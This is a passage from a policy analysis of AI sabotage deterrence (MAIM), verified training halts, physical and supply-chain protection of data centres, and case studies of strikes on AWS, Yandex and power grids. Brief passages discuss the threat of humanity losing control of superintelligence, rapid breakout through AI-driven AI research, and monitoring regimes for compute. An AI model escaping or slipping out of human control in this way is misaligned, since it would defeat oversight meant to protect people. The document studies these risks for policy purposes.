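A state that expects sabotage has a reason to finish sooner because, as Mazarr points out, whichever side reached superintelligence before an attack could use it to prevent the attack. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's research with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Arnold describes how this might lead to a first strike. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it concludes that it had better attack first. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also warns of an "imperative to strike first" when a state thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

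Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could protect its sites against attack, make its progress hard for enemies to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on red lines. If a rival did the same, each country would know less about the other's projects and have more reason to assume the worst.

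Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence, and that agreed limits would reduce those dangers. They add that a state that hardened its project and refused to talk would at least make its intentions clear.

This defence depends on what governments would do if nobody recommended MAIM to them. Mazarr reports that neither side yet thought in these terms when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model. If that continues, a public doctrine of sabotage might create the fear it is meant to manage. But if governments come to expect a decisive moment even without such a doctrine, Hendrycks and Khoja's rules are probably better than none.

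Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is also a poor defence of MAIM, because a race under threat of sabotage would probably be secretive as well as fast.

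RAND researchers have since proposed ways to keep the peace without threats of sabotage. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a broad effort to make AI sites and society harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and say outright that they aren't trying to restrict the pace of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would invite panic. Someone who thinks the world needs more time to make AI safe would object instead that neither RAND proposal is designed to provide it.

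### Whether sabotage happens, and whether peace follows

Some of these objections are reasons to expect less sabotage. A state won't attack a dangerous project if it fails to notice the project, fears nuclear retaliation, or doubts that the attack would work. Norms against attacking commercial sites also make sabotage less likely, though they restrain missile strikes much more than cyberattacks, which states already carry out.

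False alarms, unclear red lines and the pressure to strike first are reasons to doubt only that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. If anything, they make attacks more likely. The argument that a determined state would keep racing despite the threats doesn't rule out sabotage either, because its rivals might attack in response to their threats failing.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the sequence, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent for the whole sequence.

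The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China carries out sabotage that causes a six-month delay, and about a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. But anyone who accepts them should think effective sabotage considerably more likely than the settlement it is meant to produce. Delaney adds that even a settlement might not last unless each side could verify that the other was keeping to it.

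### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare a world of mutual sabotage with three other futures. In one, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development (an "Off Switch") and later agree to a halt. In another, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, "Light-Touch", private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they did when Barnett and Scher wrote. They rate each future for four dangers, including a lasting and harmful political order such as a worldwide dictatorship.

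| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lasting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements too, and they reflect MIRI's view that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Barnett and Scher prefer mutual sabotage to an American race in some respects, because sabotage slows AI development and needs little cooperation, but they still consider it unacceptably dangerous.

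Deterrence through threats of sabotage may not last. Its stability depends on "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level its rivals will tolerate. The rivals have to detect the attempt and stop it within that time. If AI systems can do AI research, breakout might be very quick even with limited compute. Countries could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but that would take the kind of agreement that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. Barnett and Scher also wonder whether sabotage can be repeated, since each side would strengthen its defences and might eventually be able to block the other's attacks.

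Their other reason would apply even if deterrence worked. The United States and China might convince each other that neither was seeking dominance, but still hurry towards superintelligence for economic reasons. One of them could then lose control of what it built. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by proposing threats of sabotage against the most dangerous research methods, whatever the motive, but rivals would still have the problem of recognising those methods from outside.

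### A verified halt, and who would enforce it

In the halt that Scher and colleagues describe, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the total number of operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

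To check compliance, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones through company reports, intelligence, inspections and monitoring of power use. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access.

The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible in this case because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and the coalition could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

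Such a halt would address many of the critics' objections to MAIM. A limit on the number of operations used in training is a far clearer red line than recursive self-improvement, and inspectors can see what satellites can't. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and checking them would expose both military and civilian secrets. A halt avoids part of this problem by limiting the size of a training run, whatever its purpose. It would still require governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this did not exist when they wrote.

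Hendrycks and Khoja object that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt needs enforcement. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and allow countries to escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time in 2023 that the members of such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

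Both plans therefore ultimately depend on a threat of force. Under a halt, countries would at least have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and a smaller country would easily believe a joint threat from the United States and China. But if one of those two broke the agreement, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power's homeland, as under MAIM. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves.

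## The case for protecting power, sites and staff

Mutual sabotage and a verified halt both depend on someone being able to stop a dangerous AI project by force. Other analysts favour deterrence by denial, which would make this much harder by protecting the project's power, sites and staff. Such protection also helps against storms, thieves and ordinary breakdowns, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

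The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) makes the broadest version of this case. The think tank worked on it with graduate researchers from Columbia University between February and June 2026, relying mostly on public documents, industry surveys and news reports. The paper focuses more on public services than on superintelligence. Over half of American government agencies are adopting AI agents, so losing a data centre could interrupt government work as well as research. It cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. The survey measures worry rather than actual intrusions, for which there is no reliable count because data centre owners don't have to report them.

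### The $20,000 attack

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes a more alarming claim. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the American government on AI and security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and builders of data centres. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators.

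One operator estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component of such a site for under $20,000. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long it would take to restart the site, the answer was "A year? Six months at least." They conclude that someone with $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion facility for more than six months. The published version omits the method, the component and the site's name at the request of people they interviewed.

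Withholding the details was responsible, but outsiders have to take the main claim on trust. They can check that AI data centres cost billions of dollars and that some equipment has a waiting list of years, but not whether the attack would work or what the $20,000 includes, since the operator attached a condition that is partly blacked out. The repair time is one person's answer to a hypothetical question. It may assume that the owner would wait in the normal queue for parts, and the brothers say that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the unredacted version circulated in the White House, so some officials have been able to judge for themselves.

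Perrigo also reports that the brothers heard of a real attack on a component at a similar data centre. If the attack had succeeded, it would have closed the data centre for months. That account is anonymous too. It suggests that somebody thought such an attack was worth trying, but not that it is cheap or likely to work.

The claim doesn't have to be certain to justify acting on it, because the brothers put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars. If a $2 billion site has a useful life of five years, losing six months would waste a tenth of the investment, or about $200 million. A $300,000 fix would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a loss by more than 0.15 percentage points. But the operators said only that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and a state could afford a more expensive one.

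### What the main protections achieve

If replacement equipment would take two years to arrive, a spare in a warehouse shortens the outage to the time needed to move and install it. Few owners want to pay for expensive machinery they may never use, but a shared reserve costs each of them much less, as long as their sites can use the same models. Anthropic has recommended that the American government build strategic reserves of important grid components and turbines, and use loans and loan guarantees to increase domestic production.

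A second power source keeps a site running when the first fails, but it is only worth having if a single event is unlikely to disable both. It is expensive, although many developers already pay for on-site generation because of the wait for a grid connection.

Spreading work over several sites lets a project continue if one of them is damaged. In the most thorough arrangement the American Security Project describes, an operator duplicates everything, including the AI chips, and keeps standby sites hundreds of miles apart. Few developers would leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle, especially when only about 1 per cent of data centre capacity is vacant. They are more likely to keep every site busy and decide in advance which work to suspend in an emergency. A developer could, for example, pause less urgent experiments at one site to make room for a training run from another. This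 costs little in advance, but it only works if the receiving site has suitable chips and an up-to-date copy of the model.

The second site also has to be secure. Harris and Harris point out that an attacker who disables a well-guarded data centre may force the developer to continue somewhere the model is easier to steal. In a race, protecting a model from theft therefore also requires protecting its data centre from destruction.

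Emergency responses are faster when it is already agreed who will allocate scarce power, repair shared equipment and investigate the cause. According to the American Security Project, no US federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on data centres. It wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to take on that role and to run joint exercises with the agencies responsible for water, energy and communications. A fast investigation would also make escalation less likely if the cause was an accident. Harris and Harris want any attack to be attributable, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. Their plan thus includes deterrence by punishment as well as by denial.

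Simple improvements could begin at once, but protection against a superpower's best spies and saboteurs would take years. One expert the brothers consulted thought that preparing to withstand most standard operations by leading cyber powers would take at least 18 months to two years. Withstanding their top-priority operations would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams have studied whether existing data centres could reach that level, and have tentatively concluded that the centres can't.

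The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI compute by 2030, and $2 billion in physical and cyber defences. The first figure rests on a management consultancy's study of demand for compute and the second on a property adviser's guide to data centre prices. The think tank doesn't show how it derived its totals from them, so both are best treated as rough guesses. The ratio is still informative, since 250 times as much money would go on capacity as on defences. Companies want much of that capacity anyway, but if they fill it with paying customers as soon as it opens, it will add much less resilience than the size of the investment would suggest.

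### Equipment made in China

American data centres and the grids that supply them contain a lot of Chinese equipment, and Harris and Harris heard from operators that some parts have no other supplier. A Chinese manufacturer, under orders from its government, might build in hidden access for spying on the equipment or disabling it. China could also delay replacement parts after an attack, and Harris and Harris expect such delays to look like ordinary shortages.

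Evidence of deliberate tampering is limited. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute, cite the discovery in early 2025 of undocumented cellular radios in Chinese-made solar and battery equipment shipped to the United States. An undocumented radio is a good reason to inspect equipment, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended sabotage. Collins and Bronk also cite specialists in industrial control systems who worry less about built-in flaws than about hackers, who can attack from any country. The two researchers still consider built-in access worse if it exists, since the only remedy may be to replace the equipment.

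Collins and Bronk's main finding concerns American computing abroad. They found 147 power plants in Southeast Asia with Chinese links and a combined capacity of about 34 gigawatts. They started with a public database of plants, searched by hand for Chinese owners, and then used two AI models to check for omissions. The total includes plants in which the Chinese owner has only a minority stake. Nearly half of the capacity is in Indonesia, where much of it powers nickel smelters. Thailand has no Chinese-owned plants, but in some months it imports nearly a quarter of its electricity from Laos, through a system with heavy Chinese involvement. The count shows where China might have influence over electricity supply, but not whether it could cut off a particular data centre.

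Collins and Bronk want the United States and its allies to offer such countries data centres and power plants as a package, which they call "Datacenters and Dynamos". American, German, Japanese and South Korean export credit agencies would help finance the package and would restrict Chinese ownership. Collins and Bronk give no total cost, but for comparison they cite an estimate that removing the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Germany's telephone networks could cost nearly $2.5 billion, which suggests that choosing suppliers carefully at the start is cheaper.

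Analysts disagree about how much equipment to replace. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control every step from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University proposes that the government rank energy technologies by how exposed they are to hackers and how much damage their failure would do. The United States might then keep buying simple Chinese components while developing its own alternatives to the most important digital ones. Krejsa's approach is more realistic for a country in a hurry, because replacing everything would take years and slow the construction of the spare capacity that resilience depends on.

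### Vetting and supporting staff

Strong buildings don't help much against an employee whom a foreign government is blackmailing. A senior researcher at a leading American developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" of its employees were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers described the pressure through relatives that Hendrycks warned of. It starts with obstacles to a relative's career or medical care and sometimes goes as far as imprisonment. They said the Chinese state also targets some American citizens of Chinese origin.

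The brothers recommend detailed checks on family and travel, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and access to personal phones and laptops. They consider the government's clearance process too slow and would let private firms do the checks. An executive order would allow developers to hire and dismiss people based on the results, and protect developers from lawsuits for wrongful dismissal. The brothers acknowledge that the US Constitution would obstruct some measures against insiders, and that heavy security frustrates researchers.

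Screening by nationality or ancestry would be unfair to many people and not very effective. If a developer had 500 researchers, 100 of them Chinese nationals, and Beijing was putting pressure on two of them, excluding all 100 would remove those two, but the company would also lose 98 loyal researchers. It would do nothing about an employee of another nationality who had debts or a grievance. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. Such suspicion has also done damage in the United States recently. The Justice Department ended its "China Initiative", a campaign against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese descent as suspects.

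Excluding foreign researchers also has a strategic downside. Collins and Bronk want to keep Chinese companies away from American chips, but they think it much better to welcome vetted Chinese researchers to Silicon Valley than to drive them to Hangzhou. Harris and Harris also want to keep foreign talent, and suggest expanding a programme that gives foreigners limited access to work at American national laboratories.

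To reduce the danger, developers could apply the same checks to everyone with access to the most sensitive systems, whatever their origin, and require two people to approve any action that could ruin a training run. Staff support matters as much as vetting. An engineer whose parents have been threatened needs someone to tell, and will probably keep quiet if reporting the threat is likely to get them fired. Legal help, protection at home and a promise of continued employment would make the engineer more likely to tell the company in time.

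### The rules in force in 2026

The United States recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, each with a federal agency responsible for its security, but data centres are not among them. Sites that host federal data must meet federal security standards. At other sites, according to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks on staff. Federal cybersecurity oversight covers 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity system, according to Krejsa.

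Some existing rules have been expiring. A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025, and an extension ran only until 30 September 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, reported in June that a law on the security of the government's own data centres was also about to lapse, with no apparent replacement.

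The government has done more about foreign equipment. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over the security of the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. The order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*). It covers software and remote-access services as well as hardware, and could force operators to isolate or replace equipment they already use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid*).

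Pressure to designate AI as critical infrastructure has grown. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed designating the whole AI sector and putting CISA in charge, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026). Designation would give companies access to federal security services and tools. But choosing a lead agency could be contentious because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026).

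Designation also worries civil libertarians. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups have spent months lobbying to have AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Many people lawfully oppose data centres, for reasons such as their own electricity bills. A law that encouraged companies to report threats would need to stop them from reporting protesters.

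The European Union's NIS2 Directive already applies to most medium-sized and large data centre operators, cloud providers and energy companies. They must manage risks to their computer systems and the premises that house them, including risks from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. For the most important operators, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. A companion directive on critical entities provides for background checks on people in sensitive jobs, but exempts digital infrastructure from most of its requirements. It gave governments until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, including energy companies. Several member states were late in putting NIS2 into national law, so protection varies between countries.

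Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That entitles operators to more government support in an emergency but doesn't in itself impose new duties on them. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to put larger data centres under a regulator and require them to manage risks and report serious incidents. Sabotage for a foreign power can carry a life sentence under the National Security Act 2023.

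China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover energy and communications, among other sectors. Operators must run background checks on staff in key security posts, prefer secure and trustworthy products, and submit purchases that might affect national security for review. The authorities decide which facilities count and don't publish a list, so outsiders can't easily tell which AI data centres are covered. Some Chinese companies restrict their staff more directly. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports.

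### Who pays

In all four places, operators normally pay for the security of their own sites and recover the cost from customers where they can. They have good commercial reasons to avoid downtime, since they may lose customers, but less reason to guard against a foreign attack that would mainly harm the country as a whole. If an attack set a company back six months, the country may lose its lead in a technology its government considers vital.

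Harris and Harris would therefore have private investors in a national project pay for making AI more capable, in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight. Full public funding would be difficult because the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, equal to almost 20 per cent of the American government's discretionary budget. But if the government paid for security, companies might choose exposed sites or unreliable suppliers, knowing that taxpayers would cover the consequences. Minimum standards would limit this, with public money reserved for protection beyond what any company needs for its own business.

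### Whether protection would alarm rivals

Harris and Harris propose almost exactly the kind of sealed-off project that Hendrycks and his co-authors feared would leave rivals no option but missiles. They want a new, heavily secured data centre away from cities, partly because it would be harder to observe there and local public records would reveal less about it. They also want a "substantial lead" over China, and think the project must include offensive operations against rival projects from the start. A Chinese official reading this could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to win the race and sabotage its rivals.

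The brothers reply that the present situation is dangerous too. Several security specialists they interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought the most likely outcome was that an American developer would get close to superintelligence, and China would then steal its model, sabotage its work and finish the project itself. In that case, weak security would have made the race closer without making anyone safer. OpenAI told Perrigo that the brothers' claims about its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable.

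Saboteurs may also be domestic. The American Security Project considers Americans more likely than foreign states to physically attack data centres in the United States, and reports that opponents of AI have already done so. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept the need for security against criminals and terrorists, so the disagreement is about whether to defend against states as well. Limiting security to criminals and terrorists is difficult. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or support such groups, which can then use methods most analysts associate with governments. And a weakness that lets a rival quietly interrupt a training run may also let the rival, or somebody else, steal the model.

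Stored spare parts, a second power supply and plans to move work between sites make sabotage less effective without hiding what the developer is doing, so they are far less alarming to rivals than secret sites or an offensive unit. A government that wanted to be secure and reassure its rivals could invest heavily in fast recovery, protect its models from theft, and let other countries verify the size and purpose of its largest sites. Inspections would create some new opportunities for spying, and the brothers say that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They leave room for agreements that rely on tamper-proof monitoring built into chips instead of trust, but in 2025 they thought this technology was still years away.

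## How long attacks on power and data centres have stopped them

Harris and Harris relied on specialists' predictions when they warned that a cheap attack could close a data centre for more than six months. Attacks on large commercial data centres in two wars in 2026 have since provided evidence of the actual effects. Attacks on electricity supply have a longer record. Most of the severe cases come from open war, in which the attacker can strike again during repairs. The peacetime cases are smaller, and some of the most useful are accidents.

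### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

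AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. It warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the scale of damage", in a statement quoted by SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon. Customers of the taxi and delivery platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the software provider Snowflake had trouble using their services.

Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building by dividing each region of their networks into availability zones. Each zone is a group of buildings far enough from the other zones that one fire or flood shouldn't stop them all. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region, so a customer who kept copies in two zones could have lost both. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

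Many did so, or had already arranged for it to happen automatically. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*, an essay published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, stresses how much kept working, with traffic going to other zones and regions and service getting worse for a time instead of ending. Further Iranian attacks damaged the Bahraini facilities again in March and April, and Amazon then said that restoring services completely would probably take months. The essay's suggestion that Iran failed to cause lasting disruption to the data centres is therefore hard to accept as a description of the buildings.

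The two accounts mostly describe different things. A company with a recent copy of its data in Europe could be running again quickly while the damaged site stayed closed, but one without a copy had to wait or rebuild its systems elsewhere from whatever data it had. Some customers may also have been legally unable to move, because many governments require certain data to stay in the country. RUSI questions whether such laws are flexible enough for services that depend on moving abroad in an emergency.

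The strikes also affected planned data centres. Pure DC, a British operator, paused all its investment in the region after one of its sites in the Emirates was damaged. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East now. If investors stay away, the region will lose more computing capacity than the drones destroyed. But the Gulf still has the cheap energy and government money that brought data centres there, and RUSI advises against hasty conclusions.

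### Whether Iran meant to hit them

RUSI considers it "highly likely" that Iran struck the Emirati sites deliberately. Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data centre is large. The Revolutionary Guards, which control Iran's drones and missiles, told state media that the attacks were meant to find out how such facilities supported enemy military and intelligence work. The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included sites linked to American technology companies.

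The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tasnim published it ten days after the strikes. Iran could have adopted the policy after seeing how much attention the strikes received. The precision of the strikes and the Guards' statement are better evidence that the attack was intentional, at least in the Emirates. In Bahrain, debris caused the damage on 1 March, so Iran may have been aiming at something else. It is also unclear whether Iran's leaders or a local commander chose the targets.

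RUSI suggests three motives for Iran's strikes: to impose costs on the Gulf states and on American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war. It thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the buildings it struck, which also affects whether the strikes were legal. According to a Euronews report that SMEX quotes, Iran listed most of the sites because of their part in developing AI or in coordinating cloud services. That is the closest link to AI in the record, but Iran objected to AI that helped its enemies fight and wasn't trying to delay superintelligence.

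RUSI calls Iran's strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. The Strategist describes them as part of a pattern that began with Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2022. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran during the same war, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Yandex

In October 2026 Ukraine did much more damage to a single company, Yandex. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, its best-known taxi app and a large cloud business, and it trains its own AI models. Over four nights, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir.

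The last of these strikes, early on 11 October, stopped the Vladimir site completely. More than 80 of Yandex's cloud services failed, according to The Moscow Times' *Дроны атаковали третий дата-центр «Яндекса» за неделю* (2026). People could not order taxis in Russian cities, or in Serbia, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, and customers of some shops and banks also had problems. About 5,000 people nearby lost electricity, and heating and water stopped too. Later that morning the regional governor said that heat, water and 80 per cent of the power supply were back, but the data centre stayed closed.

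Yandex recovered faster than the damage suggested. It had repaired many of its products by 13 October, according to BFM.ru's *«Яндексу» удалось всего за несколько дней починить многие продукты и сервисы* (2026), although its cloud business was still in emergency mode on 12 October. The key functions of every service were working by 29 October, about three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026).

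Three data centres were still standing, and Yandex said it had built reserve capacity before the attacks. It has since been spreading its cloud computing over new, independent sites around Russia, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Yandex had expected to be attacked, and its preparation seems to have worked.

On 10 November Yandex said that its engineers had recovered 97.16 per cent of customers' data in its cloud and could not recover the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, or tens of millions of files. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, and Yandex now switches backups on by default. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that by 2 December Yandex had restored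 99.99 per cent of access to files on Yandex Disk, its storage service for the public.

The buildings will take longest to restore. Soon after the strikes, the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, until roughly April 2027. Nobody can check this industry forecast yet. It matches the minimum that the head of security gave Harris and Harris, but it concerns three heavily bombarded sites in a country that sanctions prevent from buying the best chips openly. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a much smaller attack would close an American site for as long.

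Yandex also withdrew its 2026 financial forecasts, which had included revenue growth of about 20 per cent, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). Russia lost a noticeable part of its computing. The sites Ukraine hit in October, including some belonging to the state-controlled bank Sber, had held about 11 per cent of the country's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

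### Single attacks on the grid

Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather see a state disable a data centre's power supply than bomb the data centre. The Gulf and Yandex strikes damaged the buildings themselves, so they are not good evidence of the effects of losing power alone. Several deliberate attacks on power supplies are better evidence, and their durations are well known.

| Attack | Who lost power | Time until full restoration | Setting |
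|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 (cyberattack) | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Limited war in eastern Ukraine |
| Kyiv, December 2016 (cyberattack) | Part of the city, about a fifth of its demand | About 1 hour | Limited war in eastern Ukraine |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 customers | About 4 days | Peace |
| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 customers | About 60 hours | Peace |
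| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 4 days | Peace |

The two cyberattacks on Ukraine, which the United States and other governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, are the best-known blackouts caused by hackers. They are also the closest in the table to what supporters of MAIM have in mind, since a major power carried them out deniably and without starting a wider war. In both cases engineers restored the supply by hand. The companies hit in 2015 had to work without some of their normal control systems long after their customers had electricity again. A data centre with working generators would have had little trouble with either outage.

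Physical attacks caused longer outages than hacking did, because crews had to repair the damaged equipment. In the most recent case, which was also one of the worst, arsonists cut power to a large, mostly residential part of south-west Berlin on 3 January 2026, in freezing weather. The grid company reconnected customers in stages, starting the next day, and finished on 7 January, a day earlier than it had forecast. It was the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. Hospitals and care homes depended on emergency generators, and some residents moved to temporary shelters.

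A far-left group calling itself the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for one serious blackout, which mainly affected householders. Its statement complained about AI's energy use, among many other things, so opposition to AI may already have been part of the motive. The blackout of September 2025 had more to do with technology. It reached Adlershof, a district of research institutes and high-tech firms, and an anonymous letter claiming responsibility said these were the target. Companies there lost two to three days of normal work.

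In all three peacetime cases, repair crews worked safely and could draw on the rest of a functioning grid, and the damage was small by the standards of a national power system. The longest outage lasted four days, far short of the six months or more that people fear for specialised equipment. A state with more resources could presumably cause a longer one.

### Years of bombardment

Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's power system, which began in October 2022, have caused far greater losses than the cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016. By mid-2024, damage, destruction and occupation had put roughly two-thirds of the country's pre-war generating capacity out of action. That autumn, the IEA warned that Ukraine could be short of up to 6 gigawatts in the winter, about a third of its peak demand.

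Individual blackouts usually ended quickly. On 23 November 2022, Russian strikes temporarily cut off most electricity users in Ukraine and disconnected all its nuclear power stations from the grid. Engineers reconnected the stations within two days, but they could not replace lost power stations as quickly, so the shortage continued. Grid operators rationed the remaining power by cutting off districts in turn, and in the worst periods many households had electricity for only a few hours a day.

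A lasting power shortage would be a more serious problem for a large data centre than a short total blackout. Generators and batteries can cover an outage of hours or days. But a government that is short of a third of peak demand has to ration electricity, and it would struggle to justify giving a gigawatt to AI training while hospitals and homes went without. A site with its own power station might avoid rationing until the government needed that power too.

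Ukraine's digital services survived better than its power stations because, as in the Gulf, copies were stored out of the attackers' reach. Shortly before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, parliament changed the law to let the government store its data abroad. RUSI points out that the country has kept expanding its digital public services throughout the Russian attacks.

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut power for a few hours, while the attacks since 2022 have caused years of shortage, mainly because Russia has put far more effort into them. Russia has needed thousands of missiles and drones to cause that shortage and has had to keep attacking to maintain it. The campaign shows what sustained attacks on a grid can do, but it goes far beyond grey-zone activity, so a rival trying to avoid war with a nuclear power could not copy it.

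### How far hackers would have to go

Some people worry that AI will let hackers do to power grids what Russia has done with missiles. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a catastrophic attack, one that did $100 billion of economic damage, would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

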